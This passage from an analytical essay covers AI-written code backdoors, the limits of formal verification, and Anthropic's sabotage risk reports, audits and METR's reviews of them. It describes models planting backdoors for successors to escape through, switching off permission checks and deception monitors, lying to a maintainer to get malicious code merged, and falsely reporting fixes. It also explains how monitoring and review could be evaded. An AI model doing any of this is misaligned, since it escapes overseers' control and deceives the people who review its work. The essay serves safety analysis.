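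The proofs are about the compiled programs, so they don't depend on trusting the compiler. Thompson's altered compiler added a secret password to the login program, which a proof about the source code would have missed. If the specification ruled out extra passwords, no one could have proved that the compiled program met it.

Every such proof rests on assumptions. Anthropic's proofs cover compiled code for RISC-V processors, running in a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. If the model doesn't match how a real machine behaves, the guarantee may not hold on that machine. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on other kinds of processor and with a different standard library (quoted in Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

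Leip's team at the security firm Zellic has proved a property of a complete program for x86, the usual processor type in PCs and servers. The proof assumes a specific processor, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference with the program.

Software that a proof doesn't cover can still fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib verified in the language Lean. The fuzzing found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the verified code needed to run.

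The proofs about these libraries give useful but narrow protection against sabotage. They rule out memory errors for any input they cover, including errors that a saboteur left in on purpose. But a proof of this kind would also succeed for a login page that accepts a secret password, because the page runs without crashing.

### Understanding the specification instead of the code

When AI writes the proofs, people still have to decide what it should prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and modelling the software correctly. (Both work for Runtime Verification, which sells this expertise.) They discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 restate one of Anthropic's software toolkits in mathematical form, which led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus welcome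 the result but point out that it doesn't establish that the toolkit is correct. A proof about the mathematical restatement holds for the real code only if the two behave the same way.

People could still read much less, because a specification is usually much shorter than the program. Someone who faces 20,000 lines of new code might have to study only a few pages, but they would have to notice what those pages leave out. A reader who approved the first login specification and overlooked the need for the second would accept the program with the backdoor, and its proof would be valid.

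A specification has to limit everything the program may do if it is to rule out backdoors in general. The xz backdoor left the compression working, so a proof that decompression restores every compressed file exactly would not have ruled it out. The specification would also have had to forbid the library from interfering with other parts of the system.

Some software already has a good specification. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for that compression format. Engineers can check a specification against such a standard without knowing the code. A hospital's record system or a company's payroll program rarely has a comparable standard. The administrator who knows the hospital's rules may be unable to read a specification in mathematical notation, and would have to work through it with an engineer who can read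 it but may not know the rules.

An agent could draft the specification too, but a saboteur could leave out a condition and make it look like an oversight. People would therefore need to check the draft as carefully as they once checked code, and do so again whenever the program's purpose changed. They could also forget a condition themselves. If the specification left out the online shop's promise to delete old addresses, an agent could remove the deletion code and correctly prove that the new version meets the specification.

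## How AI companies assess the risk of backdoors in their own AI-written code

A company that can neither read all of its AI-written code nor prove it safe has to estimate how likely sabotage is. Anthropic has published several such estimates for its own models. The first, by Anthropic (2025), was a pilot that mainly assessed Claude Opus 4. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) announced it in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, explaining that it was practice for a time when the company's safety policy would require such a document. They knew of no other leading developer that had written one. Reports on stronger models followed in February, April and August 2026.

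The reports estimate the risk that a model's sabotage contributes to a later catastrophe. A rating of "very low" therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's code contains few vulnerabilities, or that nobody could insert a backdoor into it. The reports also largely leave out harm that people cause on purpose, so Jia Tan's attack on xz would be outside their scope.

### A backdoor left for a later model

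Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists eight ways a model could make a catastrophe more likely. In one, the model puts a backdoor into Anthropic's code that staff would probably miss but a later model would find.

Suppose a model helps write the program that controls who may copy Anthropic's AI models, and adds an exception for an account that nobody uses. Nothing happens for a year, until a more capable model working on the same program notices the exception and uses it to copy itself to a computer outside the company. The first model only had to write one bad rule that got through review, and didn't need to be capable of escaping or of running by itself afterwards.

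AI companies use code to control their models, as well as to protect money and customer data as most companies do. Their models may write the programs that train their successors, restrict what they can do and monitor them for misbehaviour. This gives Google, where AI writes about three quarters of new code, reason to ask what backdoors its models could leave. Anthropic expects much of the total danger from sabotage to come from internal use, partly because its models get powerful access inside the company first.

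Anthropic's estimate depends heavily on how closely people supervise the work. It would consider serious harm very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex work and people were heavily involved in reviewing it, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did large technical jobs with very little oversight, as senior engineers do.

A backdoor would be hard to get right. It would have to make an attack much easier than existing vulnerabilities do, escape the staff's notice, and still be easy for a later model to find. It would also be of little use to a vastly more capable model, which could probably break in without it. These are good reasons to think that most attempts would achieve little, though a company whose models write most of its code gives them many chances to try.

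### Motive and ability

Anthropic grades each reason for believing a risk is low as strong, moderate or weak. For code backdoors, it grades the same three reasons as moderate in each of the first three reports: the model probably has no motive, monitoring and review would probably catch it, and ordinary security measures would limit the damage. The model's limited ability is not one of them, but it supports the first two, because a model that is bad at deception would probably give itself away in tests and daily use.

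The evidence about motive comes from tests before release and from watching the model at work. Some of the tests are honeypots, staged situations that seem to offer a chance to misbehave unobserved. Opus 4.6, the main model in the February report, didn't plant backdoors in honeypots involving important internal code. Anthropic concluded that the model was very unlikely to have lasting goals that would lead to many attempts to plant backdoors.

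The February report gives this reason strong weight for dangers that require thousands of harmful acts, such as constantly doing safety research badly. It gives the reason only moderate weight for backdoors, because a few acts could be enough and tests can easily miss a rare lapse. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues also described simulations in which leading models covertly changed code. Researchers had constructed these high-stakes scenarios, so the results show that models can behave this way but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

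Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) says that if Mythos Preview put a vulnerability into code, this would more likely be a side effect of finishing some other task than the result of a more sinister motive. The model sometimes ignored instructions and common sense to get round an obstacle. For example, a model might switch off a permission check that blocks its work and never switch it back on. Anthropic had no evidence that Mythos Preview would do this in a way that reviewers would struggle to detect. Three months later, its successor Mythos 5 lied to a maintainer to get malicious code merged, also to finish a task, so the same motive can lead to deception.

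The argument from limited ability has weakened quickly. In the pilot, Anthropic described Opus 4 as unreliable on complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, and unable to hide its reasoning reliably while doing them. By April, staff were often giving Mythos Preview tasks that lasted hours or a day, and Anthropic wrote that the model still struggled with subtlety, "though less than previous models". If models are getting better at hiding things, the case that the risk is low has to depend more on detection.

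### What staff would have to notice

Anthropic has three main ways to catch a backdoor as a model writes it. Employees see what the model does while they work with it. An automated system reads records of its work afterwards and passes the most worrying to researchers, who by April were reading about 50 a week. Both a person and a Claude model review code before it enters the shared codebases.

The Claude reviewer looks for common errors, obvious vulnerabilities, and differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. That last check is well suited to finding backdoors because it comes close to examining the purpose of each piece of code. But in February the Claude reviewer couldn't block changes, and in April it ran on Opus 4.6, which may share blind spots with the newer Claude model whose code it was checking.

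The human checks depend on how well staff understand the code. The February and April reports both consider the possibility that a model would offer engineers an innocent explanation for suspicious code. An engineer can recognize a false explanation only if they know the program well enough or take the time to learn how it works. An engineer who has approved months of agent-written changes without reading them closely may have to rely on the model's explanation.

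In April, Anthropic answered part of this worry by pointing out that its staff "do not blindly trust" Mythos Preview. The model often makes mistakes, including writing vulnerable code, so staff have reason to check its work. But this safeguard weakens as the model improves, because an engineer who has found no mistakes in the last 300 changes may stop reading them. Anthropic concedes a similar point about sabotage of safety research, where it expects human checking to offer less protection as models become more reliable.

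Staff who know a model's usual mistakes may also look for those and miss a planted backdoor, which needn't resemble anything Claude does by accident. In a 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers were about three times as likely to spot a familiar flaw as an unfamiliar one.

The April update reports many tests of the automated monitors, but for human code review it describes only the procedure and gives no detection rate. Anthropic could measure that rate by adding harmless mutations to a sample of changes. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether "moderate" is the right weight for human review.

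Some of Anthropic's safeguards don't depend on staff understanding the code. Automated tests check certain security rules, such as whether two machines that should never exchange data are prevented from doing so. Limits on network traffic could make a backdoor useless even if everyone had missed it. Security-relevant code is also reviewed more consistently than early research code, which helps because a backdoor there would do the most damage.

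### Whether a saboteur would try more than once

Anthropic argues that catching even a fairly small share of backdoors would probably be enough, because a few clear cases would lead staff to restrict or withdraw the model and look for anything else it had planted.

This works well against a model that tries repeatedly. Suppose the checks have a 20% chance of catching each backdoor, independently of the others. If a model plants ten, there is an 89% chance that staff find at least one and start searching for the rest. If it plants only one, the chance is 20%.

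In the April update, Anthropic argues that a model that attacked at all would probably attack more than once. It treats each good opportunity as a separate decision, with the same probability *p* of an attack each time. Over *n* opportunities, the chance of exactly one attack is *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). For large *n*, this is at most about 37%, which occurs when *p* = 1/*n*. The chance that the model either never attacks or attacks at least twice is therefore at least about 63%.

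The 63% is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion, because most of it comes from the cases in which the model never attacks:

| Number of attacks when *p* = 1/*n* and *n* is large | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Exactly one | 37% |
| Two or more | 26% |

Among the cases with at least one attack, 58% therefore have only one. Anthropic adds that a model is unlikely to have exactly this value of *p*, but if *p* is lower, single attacks make up an even larger share. The argument holds for a model with a steady tendency to plant backdoors, because it would get many opportunities and use several of them. It gives little assurance about a model that lapses only rarely, which is also the case that tests of motive are most likely to miss.

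### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot and its February sabotage case for Opus 4.6. It read unredacted versions and asked the company further questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low and that code backdoors added little to it.

METR's main objection was that the model might do some harmful reasoning "instinctually", without writing it down. Models of this kind usually write out their reasoning before they act, and Anthropic's monitors read it. If a model could plant a simple backdoor without first reasoning about it in writing, the monitors would find nothing suspicious to read, and a reviewer would have to find the backdoor in the code. METR still considered this unlikely for Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities.

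METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed with the overall rating and with the case on code backdoors, but had two major objections to the supporting evidence:

- **Motive:** models may behave well in tests because they recognise them as tests. METR was uncertain whether Anthropic had shown that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide bad goals from its examiners.
- **Ability:** the main evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do by itself was a small survey of Anthropic's employees, which METR didn't expect to catch worrying new abilities reliably.

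METR was harsher about another part of the February report, on the risk that AI speeds up research too much. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about this risk. METR criticised the staff survey's sample size, questions and framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

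Neither objection changed METR's view of the backdoor pathway. But both concern evidence that the case relies on, and if that evidence is weaker than Anthropic thought, the case depends more on monitoring and review.

METR (2026) also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. The lack of incidents is reasonable evidence against many dangers, but hardly any against a backdoor meant for a later model, which would cause no incident until that model arrived. METR agreed with Anthropic's argument after reviewing documents and the company's answers and running its own tests of the models, but it did not inspect the code.

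### Auditing models that researchers had trained to sabotage

Anthropic relies heavily on its audits of new models, so its researchers tested whether an audit would catch a model trained to sabotage the company's work. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained three to commit sabotage, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and left two as harmless comparisons. The auditor had to identify which versions were saboteurs.

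An automated tool ran the models through simulated tasks, producing about 2,100 transcripts. It scored and summarised each transcript, then wrote an overall report on each model. Samuel Bowman, a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the harmless models.

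Without Bowman, the automated tool would have exposed only one of the three models, the one that researchers had trained to do as much damage as possible. The tool's summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the other two models' sabotage, but its overall reports left it out, and the two models' average scores were no worse than those of the harmless models. Sabotage in 20 transcripts out of 2,000 would barely move an average. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

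The comparison was unusually hard for the tool because the harmless models' extra training had made them somewhat erratic too. Treutlein and colleagues write that the tool would have succeeded by itself if they had compared the saboteurs with the ordinary Sonnet 4.5. Still, a company that reads only the totals could miss sabotage that its own tool has already found.

In one transcript, a model acting as a saboteur had to fix a program that kept running out of memory while monitoring AI systems for signs of deception. The model made the program stop checking for those signs and reported that it had fixed the problem. A test for the crash would probably have passed, but a person who read the change and knew the program's purpose would have seen at once that the program no longer checked for deception.

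The exercise was easy in one important respect, because nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide their sabotage. One of them wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues say they still need to try models that sabotage more subtly, conceal their aims, or behave well when they recognise an audit. Their success therefore doesn't answer METR's objection about models that recognise tests.

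An audit of this kind examines the model instead of the code it has written for the company. The auditor doesn't need to understand the company's codebase, which makes the method attractive where cognitive debt is high. But it can't reveal a backdoor that is already in the code. Anthropic uses new models internally on a small scale, with oversight, before it finishes assessing them, so a sabotaging model could have written some code by the time an audit exposed it. Staff would then have to search all of that code, which would require understanding it. Under a proposal known as AI control, companies would audit code from a possibly untrustworthy model as if the model were hostile, whatever its test results suggest.

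### Why the rating rose in August 2026

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the August report raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low".

| Report | Main models assessed | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
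| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger internal model | Low |

The assessed risk had risen in April because Mythos Preview was much more capable than earlier models and worked with less supervision. Anthropic considered it its best-behaved model so far, but any misbehaviour could do more harm. Anthropic had also found errors in its own training, monitoring and security, and admitted that this level of rigour wouldn't be enough for more capable models.

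In August, Anthropic gave a different reason, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, the kind of test in which Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project. The company thought its arguments probably still supported a risk rating of "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. Nobody had found a backdoor in its code. According to The Next Web, senior people at the company had disagreed about the decision.

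That detail comes from a review of the draft by Mythos 5, which had access to Anthropic's internal messages, documents and code. The model took 24 minutes and found the draft largely faithful, but criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record justified. It also objected that Anthropic had blacked out an informative incident entirely when it could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. A reviewer that can read so much so quickly is useful, but Mythos 5 was one of the models the report assessed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that oversees Anthropic, can now request an outside review of the reports but hadn't done so for this one.

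Much of the August case depends on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to get round the company's oversight without leaving evidence. Finding no sign of sabotage is good evidence that there is none if the models lack this ability, but weak evidence if they have it. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the claim is probably true for now but objects that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with such capabilities might recognise as tests. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

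thezvi also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem in time, because it had overlooked three break-ins by its models during its own tests until it searched old transcripts. This is a fair criticism, though the search also shows that a company with good records can find sabotage late. A late discovery might still be early enough for a backdoor that is waiting for a future model.

By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that entered Anthropic's production codebases. This needn't raise the risk much if people continue to review the code as carefully as before. But each engineer probably has more unfamiliar code to judge than in 2025, and in February the company treated human involvement as one of the main differences between a "very unlikely" outcome and a "highly plausible" one.

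### If a model weakens its own monitoring

In its reports, Anthropic grades a model's motives and the monitoring of that model separately, as though one would still hold if the other failed. If the model can change the monitoring, a single lapse could defeat both. In April, Anthropic acknowledged some simple ways to disable its automated monitoring, but thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit them competently unless the model's instructions described them.

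A model could weaken the monitoring without intending to help a later model, or even to avoid detection. For example, an agent assigned to speed up a slow system might switch off the monitoring because it uses computing time. That would be a side effect of its work, which is how Anthropic expected a vulnerability from Mythos Preview to arise. The next model would still benefit, because the monitoring would stay off until someone noticed.

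A company can reduce this danger by denying agents access to the monitoring code, or by having someone who knows that code approve every change to it. The reviewer would have to read the changed code, because the agent's description of it could be false. In the auditing exercise, the saboteur that stopped a program from looking for signs of deception reported that it had fixed the problem.
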